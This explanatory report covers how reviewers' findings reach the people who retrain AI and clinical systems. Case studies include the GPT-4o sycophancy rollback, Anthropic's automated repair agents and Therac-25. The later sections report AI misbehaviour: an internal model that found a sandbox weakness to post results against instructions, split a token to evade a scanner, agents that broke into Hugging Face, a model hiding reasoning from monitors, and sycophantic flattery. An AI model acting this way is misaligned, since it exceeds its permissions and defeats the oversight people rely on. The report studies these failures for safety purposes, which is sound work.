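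Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. A new model would approve 550 of those 600, of whom 22 defaulted, and another 100 applicants whom the officers refused. The default rate among the model's 650 borrowers would be 3.4% if all 100 repaid and 18.8% if all 100 defaulted. The lender can't tell from its records where in this range the true rate lies, and another year of similar records wouldn't help, because officers would still be refusing the same kind of applicant.

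Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency to compare models with human decision-makers, since the cases of more lenient people reveal more outcomes. D'Amour explains a newer method that combines the results of two groups of officers in a randomised trial. Ordinary statistical corrections for an unrepresentative sample are often not enough. According to De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, these corrections can fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew.

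The insurer has this problem with leaks. When it pays a claim, its builder opens the wall and can see how long the pipe has been dripping, but nobody looks when it refuses one. It will therefore discover wrongly paid claims much more often than wrongly refused ones, and a model trained on those discoveries could become stricter for no good reason. Sending a surveyor to a few randomly chosen refusals each month would cost money, but it would supply the missing outcomes.

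### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

A model in use can also change the outcomes that later become its training data. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using the records of 31,269 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Their models predicted which patients would die. The researchers assumed that if a model wrongly predicted a death and the doctor believed it, the patient would receive palliative care instead of treatment, and would die. The record would then appear to confirm the prediction. To imitate this, they changed "survived" to "died" for patients the model had wrongly flagged, retrained the model on the altered records, and repeated the process.

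With unaltered records, a model that the researchers updated every year did much better than one they trained only on the first two years, but it did worse with altered records.

A common measure, the AUC, did not reveal the damage. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over 50 updates, one model's AUC hardly changed, while the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die kept rising from 20%. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but the researchers reset the cut-off for predicting death after each update using partly false records, and more and more survivors scored above it.

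Models updated only on recent records got worse fastest, and keeping the original data as well slowed the decline. This is a problem for anyone whose cases have really changed, because they need recent data. False alarms also generally increased more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model less often, so careful review can protect the training data as well as patients.

Adam and colleagues also tried removing suspect records before each update. Removing every new patient who the model had predicted would die worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, which nobody could do in practice. Removing only the records with the model's least confident predictions worked less well than removing records at random. The results may overstate the benefit of the first method, since it also improved the models when none of the labels were false. The researchers call the study a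 worst-case analysis. In its harshest version, doctors believe every prediction and every wrongly flagged patient dies.

A later test used a working system and found a smaller effect. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch in 2020 to warn staff when a patient on a medical ward may be about to deteriorate. Its influence runs in the opposite direction, because when a correct warning leads to treatment that keeps the patient stable, it looks like a false alarm in the record. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and read patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used what they learned to simulate retraining. They estimated that the contaminated records would reduce AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but that the losses would add up. Leaving out patients who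 had an alert and didn't deteriorate may reduce these losses.

This effect can also mislead people who are only monitoring a model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports simulations in which clinicians successfully treated more of the patients a model flagged. The model's measured accuracy fell significantly, although its predictions hadn't changed. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was saving patients.

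The cleanest data comes from cases that the model did not influence. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs recent data from ordinary care without the model, which a hospital can get by withholding the model's scores for some patients. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) argues that a randomised control group gives an unbiased evaluation, as does pausing the model. Using a control group is ethically difficult because its patients lose any benefit the model brings.

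The insurer's choice is easier because householders lose nothing if reviewers judge 500 random claims each month before seeing the system's proposals. But only about ten of those files would contain a bank statement without a receipt, so the decisions would be more useful for checking a model than for training it on class B.

For all other claims, the insurer should record whether the reviewer saw the proposal before deciding. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), researchers who simulated these effects in hospitals similarly recommended tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, because most of the suggested remedies depend on that information.

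### Testing the repair

#### Keeping some failures back

Curators should set some failures aside before they design a repair. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test for medical AI, shows what can happen otherwise. Its developers published 30% of the test cases, kept the rest private, and built two systems to exploit the published ones. One was a language model with the published cases and recommended answers pasted into its prompt, and the other was a smaller model fine-tuned on 330 examples. Both did almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

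Ordinary training figures don't show whether a model has trained on its test cases. As *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, such a model has the same falling training error and rising score as one that has really improved. A curator can cause the same problem without any training by rewording a prompt until every example passes.

The insurer could use 70 of a month's 100 class B overrides to design the repair and keep the other 30 to test it. Closely related claims should go in the same group. If one storm flooded a whole street, the neighbours' claims will be so alike that a repair designed using half of them would almost certainly pass a test on the other half.

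Afterwards, all 100 can go into the regression test, a stored set of past failures that every new version must handle correctly before release. It will catch old errors that return, for example when somebody restores an earlier prompt. Curators have to keep its answers up to date. If a hidden-leak claim was marked "refuse" before the insurer changed its policy, it needs a different answer now, unless the stored case includes the policy that applied at the time.

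#### Fresh cases

A new version can handle every stored failure correctly and still get the next householder's claim wrong. Curators therefore need to test it on fresh claims of the same kind, in this case claims with a bank statement and no receipt. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

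If a test finds no failures, the error rate is probably below about 3 divided by the number of cases. Thirty clean cases show only that the rate is probably below 10%, which is a weak result for a repair that affects 200 claims a month. With 300 clean cases, the limit falls to about 1%, so the insurer can expect no more than about two class B errors a month. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

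The insurer receives about 200 such claims a month, so collecting 300 would take six weeks. A language model could write them faster, but 300 variations on a few invented claims would not be independent cases. If the people who check the answers miss half of the errors, as the insurer's reviewers do for class B, finding no errors in the 300 claims shows only that the true error rate is below about 2%.

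#### New errors elsewhere

The system gets 9,600 decisions a month right. If the new prompt removes all 200 class B errors but gets 1% of those 9,600 decisions wrong, it creates 96 new errors. Overall accuracy would still rise from 96% to 97%, and a manager who looked only at that figure would approve the release. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* criticises judging updates only by such totals, because an update that improves a model can also introduce errors that harm the people and systems relying on it. The new errors may be harder to catch than the old ones, since reviewers have no reason to expect them.

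To find new errors caused by the change, curators can run the old and new versions on 1,000 random recent claims and read only those where the answers differ. If 30 differ, reading them takes four and a half hours, compared with 150 hours for all 1,000. A person has to judge each difference, because the old answer may be an error that reviewers missed. This comparison can't reveal errors that both versions make, but the audit sample of accepted outputs can.

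#### Releasing in stages

Some faults appear only in real use. The Mayo Clinic starts with a limited release of a new program to check that it receives the right scans and returns results quickly enough. Volunteer radiologists then try it in their normal work. If it proves safe and useful, the clinic makes it available to everyone, usually at one site first.

The insurer could first run the new version in the background without showing anyone its answers, then use it for a tenth of claims. If it got 1% of previously correct decisions wrong, about ten householders would be at risk in the first month instead of 96. The insurer should decide beforehand how many new errors would make it return to the old version, because a team that has spent weeks on a repair may otherwise find reasons to delay.

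#### Watching for the error's return

After the release, curators should count class B overrides each month, but a lower count might only mean that reviewers have stopped noticing the error. The insurer can check this by auditing a sample of the refusals that reviewers accepted where the file has no receipt.

Errors may also disappear because the system no longer receives the cases in which they could occur. At the Mayo Clinic, the weekly number of runs dropped to zero for two programs. Somebody had changed the description attached to the scans used by the first, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, so the routing software no longer recognised them. Support staff ran the program on request until the team had updated the routing rules. A change to the clinic's technical systems had cut the second program, which outlines the prostate, off from its images. The team formally withdrew it because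 an alternative model was already in use elsewhere. A chart of errors alone could have made both programs seem to be improving. The insurer should record how many claims with bank statements it processes, as well as how many it gets wrong.

The clinic's monitoring covers over 10,000 program runs a week. Staff receive automatic alerts about technical faults, check weekly figures for unusual changes, and ask users for their views before each program's annual review. Anyone who sees an error can file a ticket and will hear when the team has resolved it, which completes the feedback loop for those reports. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned that results were missing only when a radiologist complained.

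The account is limited as evidence because Cook and colleagues are describing their own work and give no overall error rates from before and after the change. Most of their examples also concern missing results, which are much easier to notice than wrong ones. If a program outlined the wrong tissue without any warning, someone would still have to notice the mistake.

### Five versions of a mammography program

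Few published accounts follow a system through several repairs with test results for each version. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) does this for Celsus, a commercial program that looks for signs of breast cancer. In 2021 and 2022, Moscow's health department tried Celsus at 112 medical facilities, where it processed about 593,000 examinations.

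Radiologists could click "agree" or "disagree" for each result, and the developer received their answers. The developer also received monthly reports on technical defects and on a random sample of results that an expert radiologist had checked. The testers ran each major version on a set of 100 mammograms, half of which had suspicious findings. Sensitivity is the share of suspicious mammograms that the program flagged, and specificity is the share of the others that it cleared.

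| Version | Introduced | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14.0 | Before clinical use | 0.73 | 62% | 84% | First version tested |
| 0.15.0 | Before clinical use | 0.81 | 68% | 84% | More training data, new image processing, changes to the network |
| 0.16.0 | Month 9 of monitoring | 0.91 | 84% | 86% | More training data, a new type of finding, standard risk categories |
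| 0.17.0 | Month 15 of monitoring | 0.94 | 92% | 78% | More training data, a different network, further types of finding |
| 0.18.0 | Before public insurance covered its use in January 2023 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% | Not described |

The improvement from 0.73 to 0.91 is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 mammograms. The drop from 0.94 to 0.91 could easily be due to chance, since the difference in sensitivity between the last two versions amounts to three or four mammograms. Vasilev and colleagues also report that the average rate of technical defects fell from 9% to 1%. Some of those defects came from badly configured scanners and technicians' mistakes, so the developer wasn't responsible for all of that improvement.

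The radiologists' clicks may have contributed little to these improvements. The first improvement came before the program entered clinical use, when the developer had only the testers' reports. After that, 33 radiologists gave 8,406 responses, about one for every 70 examinations, and disagreed in 20.8% of them. The developer can't tell from a "disagree" whether the program missed a tumour or flagged a harmless blood vessel. Radiologists' requests led to the new type of finding and the risk categories in version 0.16.0, but radiologists couldn't have made those requests with two buttons, so they must have reached the developer some other way.

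Each update also combined several changes, and every one with a published description included more training data. The extra data alone, rather than feedback, might explain the improvement. The researchers repeatedly tested the system on the same 100 mammograms, and the developer received a report after the early tests, so it could have adjusted later versions to suit those images. Two of the researchers worked for the developer. The study didn't record how many cancers radiologists found or how many healthy women they called back, so it can't show whether patients benefited.

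The monthly expert scores rose overall but dipped in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the dip to a change of expert in month 15. But version 0.17.0 arrived in the same month, and neither expert scored both the old and new versions, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

A staged release could have answered some of these questions. If the testers had given each new version to a random half of the 112 facilities first, they could have compared the two halves over the same months. The same expert could have scored results from both halves without knowing which version produced them. To isolate the effect of the radiologists' feedback, the developer would also have had to build two versions from the same extra data, using the feedback in only one.

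## How AI laboratories bring human findings back into training

Radiologists who used Celsus could send its developer little more than an "agree" or a "disagree". AI laboratories, the companies that train large general-purpose models, collect similar clicks from millions of users, but they also employ people to describe in words what is wrong with a model. The same company usually controls the training data, the tests and the release, so findings can reach the people who act on them more directly than in a hospital or an insurer's office. Even so, in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, that some of its own expert testers had doubts about.

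### Who reviews a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI first fine-tuned a model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered prompts, OpenAI rated the answers with several reward signals, and training made highly rated answers more likely. The signals included whether an answer was correct, safe and popular with users. Before a release, staff ran stored tests and experts tried the model by hand. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

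People's judgements enter this process at different points.

| Reviewer | What they provide | Where it usually goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract raters | Model answers, or a choice between two answers | Training data, reward signals, comparisons of versions |
| Expert testers | Impressions after long use | The release decision |
| Safety staff and red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) | Harmful outputs they managed to provoke | The release decision, then new tests and training |
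| Users | Thumbs up or down, preferences, how often they return | Reward signals and A/B results |

The amount of thought behind a judgement varies enormously. A user can click thumbs up or thumbs down in about a second. Surge AI, a company that supplies raters, had 490 of them compare GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, in a double-blind study. They spent 750 hours on 850 conversations, an average of about 53 minutes each.

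Reviewers also differ in how much power they have over releases. In early 2025, OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but most of them concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress. It describes no rule for how much weight to give the expert testers' impressions.

### What a score leaves out

Suppose a tester tells a chatbot that she has stopped taking her heart tablets because she feels fine, and it congratulates her on trusting her body. She writes, "Praised me for stopping. Should have told me to ring my doctor." From her comment, a curator can learn what the model did and what it should have done, and could write twenty similar test cases that afternoon. If the tester could only click thumbs-down, the curator couldn't distinguish her complaint from that of someone who found the answer too long. A real patient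 who had stopped the tablets might well have clicked thumbs-up.

User feedback can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people by flattering or agreeing with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o case describes sycophantic answers as ones that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without being any better.

The weight of each reward signal can also change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users give the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The ranking switches at 37.5%, even though the individual scores stay the same. The tester's written objection doesn't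 count toward the total unless somebody turns it into a reward signal or a test.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

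By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

#### OpenAI's two accounts

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for relying too much on short-term feedback and overlooking how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this account "relatively thin" but compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good report on a technical outage.

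In that second account, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new model generally did well on the stored tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's written guide to model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it required before release measured it. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the favourable figures despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

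The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests also counted those ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on such a test. The testers were judging something other than user ratings, so their disagreement with the A/B result should have prompted a closer look.

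#### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their account agrees with OpenAI's on the main sequence of events but makes the warning sound more specific. Four employees said users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

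In OpenAI's account, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack but nobody entered it in the test results. In that case, the reviewers had identified the problem, but the decision-makers may have received only a vague impression of it. Outsiders can't determine whether this happened without the messages and test records.

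The reporters also found that the rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which had improved at mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI described that version as more balanced. It was probably less sycophantic than HH, but the company had kept some of the sycophancy to preserve the improvements.

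#### A finding without authority

During Robodebt, nobody told the department's secretary about the adverse rulings. At OpenAI, the people deciding on the release knew about the testers' unease but didn't give it enough weight to override good figures.

A tester's comment that a model seems "slightly off" gives decision-makers little to act on. Testers may have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, and OpenAI hasn't published how often that happened. A company that cancelled a release whenever testers had vague doubts might never improve its product.

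A less drastic rule would delay the release until somebody has tested the objection. The testers could have written 200 prompts, each containing a bad plan or a false belief, and compared the old model's answers with the new one's. This would probably have taken a few days. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so it was possible to measure.

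### Which promises outsiders can check

In its second account, OpenAI promised six changes:

- treat problems of model behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good
- give hand testing more weight
- let volunteers try some versions early
- improve its stored tests and A/B tests
- measure more thoroughly whether models follow its written guide
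- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The clearest follow-up is a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model that August, gives GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI made these measurements itself. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, so a similar score would probably have improved even if the model had learned some of the scorer's quirks. The figures from real traffic are more persuasive because they don't depend on a fixed set of prompts.

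Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. A laboratory at MIT, which had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study, found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated mental health crises. These results support OpenAI's claim that the newer model was safer, but neither directly confirms the company's sycophancy figures.

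OpenAI admitted in May that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its release process. In October, it updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) claims that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI created new tests at the same time, including one for emotional reliance.

The promise to block launches is harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the company's newest model had to pass before staff could use it widely. These tests check whether a model stays within what people want and allow. Some behavioural tests can therefore now stop a deployment, but this doesn't show that a tester who dislikes a chatbot's tone can do so. Commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT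 warned staff about competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Turning incidents into tests

By 2026, OpenAI's models could work on a task for hours or days, and some failures appeared only when staff used them. OpenAI's own account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes two such failures in a model the company was trying out internally.

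In the first case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and told it to post the results only to Slack. The public project's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, and submitted the results on GitHub. In the second case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token to reach other systems' private solutions. The model then split the token in two and reassembled it while the program was running, so the scanner did not detect the whole token.

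OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to retain them. It also built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because each action can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

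To check these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but OpenAI gives no count and warns that the model doesn't repeat the same behaviour in every replay. Staff rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out and did no damage. It might deserve a higher rating under the standard proposed earlier for claims reviewers, who rate what would have happened if nobody had noticed.

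OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It also says that improving results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the most important claim here, but OpenAI publishes no figures to support it.

In the same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI used the incident to design a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. OpenAI also keeps past jailbreaks, prompts that got round a model's safety training, as regression tests.

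Monitors' reports need similar caution. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found Astra less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, largely in tests that told it to evade monitoring, so part of the drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor. Training a model directly against a monitor's findings can hide a fault instead of removing it.

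### Anthropic's automated repairs

Once a laboratory has a test for a failure, software may do much of the repair work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced safety failures such as sycophancy with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is a larger study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. The researchers had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten kinds of failure in small open models.

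| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately "knows" to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
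| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

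The gap is the distance between the model's original score and a perfect one, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of it. The agents had to improve scores on three to five tests for each failure. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

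Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and wrote it up before seeing any score. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agents repeated this process until progress stopped, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

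Chen and colleagues report in their appendix that the repairs reduced all ten models' ability to follow instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic's public summary, however, says Claude's methods worked without degrading the models' capabilities. The repairs passed the researchers' capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

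#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked for ideas from 28 people who had each worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and written about one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

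The researchers say this isn't a direct comparison between agents and humans, because the humans submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it is probably partly luck. The strongest researchers at leading laboratories might also have done better. In Anthropic's chart for deception, the agents' 85% is an average of the best results from several long searches, while the humans' 20% is an average of six single ideas.

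The study does show that automated trial and error is cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants received $150. Starting an agent from a human idea made no clear difference to its results.

In a further trial that was closer to laboratory practice, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the 65% was measured with Petri, the automated audit whose score the agent had been optimising, so this trial lacked the independent check that the main experiment had. All of these results come from Anthropic's own researchers, who have published code that lets others try to reproduce the work on open models.

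### If repair becomes cheap

As repairs get faster, noticing failures and describing them well enough to test may become the bottleneck. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured how laboratories spend their time. Suppose it takes 20 days to notice and describe a failure and another 20 to repair it. If automation cuts the repair to two days, noticing and describing the failure take up 91% of the total time.

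The limits of Chen and colleagues' method support the idea. If a failure is too new or rare to have a test, their agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". People also had to prepare the tests, reading about 25 examples and 25 model answers for each before accepting it. The researchers suggest building software that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. A tester's note about the heart tablets would be useful raw material for this, unlike a thumbs-down.

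Faults may also become easier to find. Anthropic has described abstractive red-teaming, a pre-release search for the kinds of questions that make a model violate its intended character. People still have to define that character, and an automated search can miss faults that the definition doesn't cover.

Repair may also remain slow for the failures that matter most. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, still describe human researchers' time as the limit on alignment progress. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. They expect some harder failures to appear only after a model has worked independently for days, and an agent that waits days for each result can try far fewer methods.

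## When reviewers and curators work for different organisations

A hospital or benefits office that buys an AI model usually can't repair it the way the laboratory that made it can. The seller is often an integrator, a company that builds a product around another company's general-purpose model. A reviewer's finding then has to go through the integrator to reach anyone who can change the model, and any answer has to come back the same way.

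### One misread date

In a hypothetical benefits office, a system reads doctors' letters and proposes whether each claimant qualifies for sickness benefit. A letter must be less than three months old. On 21 September 2026, a reviewer opens a claim that the system proposes refusing on the grounds that the letter is out of date. The letter is dated 4/9/2026, which in her country means 4 September, but the system has read it as 9 April. She approves the claim and records both dates.

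At the start of the month, the model's supplier released an update that tends to read dates in the American order, but neither the office nor the integrator knows this. The supplier could fix the fault for everyone, or the integrator could fix it in its own product by adding a line to the prompt.

The office has to tell the integrator first. A doctor's letter contains health data, which the office may not be allowed to send to another company, so somebody removes the name, the address and, to be safe, the dates. The integrator then receives a complaint that the system misreads letters, without the dates, which are the only detail that matters. The office could avoid this by writing a fictional letter with the same date and checking that the system makes the same mistake. It also needs to know whom to send the letter to, and its contract may name only a salesperson.

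The integrator runs the letter through its software and gets the right answer. The software always calls the supplier's newest model, which has changed again since September, and nobody recorded which version processed the letter the first time. Even if the integrator could reproduce the error, it might have only a general support form for contacting the supplier, and no contract that obliges the supplier to reply.

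Other offices are seeing the same error. Suppose 20 offices use products built on this model, each handles 2,000 letters a month, and the model misreads one letter in 1,000. If reviewers catch 70% of these errors, each office has one or two findings a month, but together they have 28. If half of the findings get lost between office and integrator, and half of the rest between integrator and supplier, the supplier receives seven, reported under several product names and probably in different words.

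### What radiologists report

Radiologists describe several of the same gaps. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Ten were not monitoring their AI software, because many of their projects were still in early validation rather than routine use. But the researchers recruited people with experience of AI or an interest in it, and 20 of the 36 they approached declined or didn't reply, so radiologists in general may well monitor less. In a 2022 survey the paper cites, 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the software's accuracy with radiologists' diagnoses.

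One American radiologist said the vendor had offered no advice on monitoring and no way to send feedback. The radiologist also wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event" so that hospitals would know what to report. A European colleague found it hardest to get consistent agreement on which data the hospital could share.

Some hospitals had built their own routes for feedback. One was a secure channel for sending anonymised scans to the vendor. Another was a QR code that opened a form for the hospital's AI leads, who had paid time to review the cases, explain the errors to colleagues and pass the feedback on. Two of the 16 thought vendors should compensate hospitals for this work, for example with a discount or paid research time.

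Hospitals can also leave the data where it is and share only totals. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated this with old chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. Their software checked for changes in the images, in the AI's results and in how often readers agreed with those results. The researchers set it to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive AI result. If an AI normally flags 10% of scans, doubled odds mean about 18%, so a fault that affects one scan in 1,000 would almost certainly go unnoticed. A supplier also can't reproduce a failure from totals alone.

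The platform kept raw data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one trust's data after that period, so they could report two of the three measures only for the other trust. A supplier that takes six weeks to ask for a case could also find that the raw data is gone. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

### Therac-25

The best-documented case of a manufacturer failing to connect its customers' reports involves the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built to treat cancer with radiation. Only 11 were in use, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what each clinic reported and how AECL responded.

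| Overdose | Clinic | What AECL heard | AECL's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | The physicist asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it | Said this was not possible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | A patient had an apparent radiation injury | Suspected a faulty switch, changed the design, and claimed at least a 100,000-fold improvement in safety |
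| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | A patient had striped reddening on her hip | Said that the machine could not have caused it |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | A patient felt a shock and burning | Said that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | A second patient had burns, and the physicist could reproduce the fault | Reproduced it too, once he had explained how |
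| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Another patient had an overdose | Proposed a software fix for a second, different fault |

The Therac-25 is relevant because several reports of its faults reached the company that could repair the machine, but the company treated them as unrelated. The machine had ordinary software and no trained model, and the people who noticed its faults were physicists and patients rather than reviewers checking an AI's proposals.

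After the Hamilton accident, AECL wrote to four American clinics and told them to check the position of one part by eye. The letter didn't mention that a patient had been hurt. In February 1986, AECL assured the hospital in Yakima that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage to this or other patients". The hospital's staff had already looked for other explanations, and had X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Leveson and Turner point out that the staff had no reason to keep suspecting the machine.

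In Tyler, the physicist asked AECL whether it knew of other overexposures. By his account, its staff said no, although the company already knew about the Hamilton injury and the complaint from Yakima. An outside engineering firm ruled out an electrical fault, and the clinic put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the machine burned another patient, who died within three weeks. If the clinic had known about Hamilton and Yakima, it would have had good reason to wait.

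The customer's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the machine's operator until they could make the fault happen at will. It appeared only when somebody corrected an entry quickly, as an experienced operator would. The engineer at AECL, the manufacturer, could not reproduce it until Hager told him about the speed.

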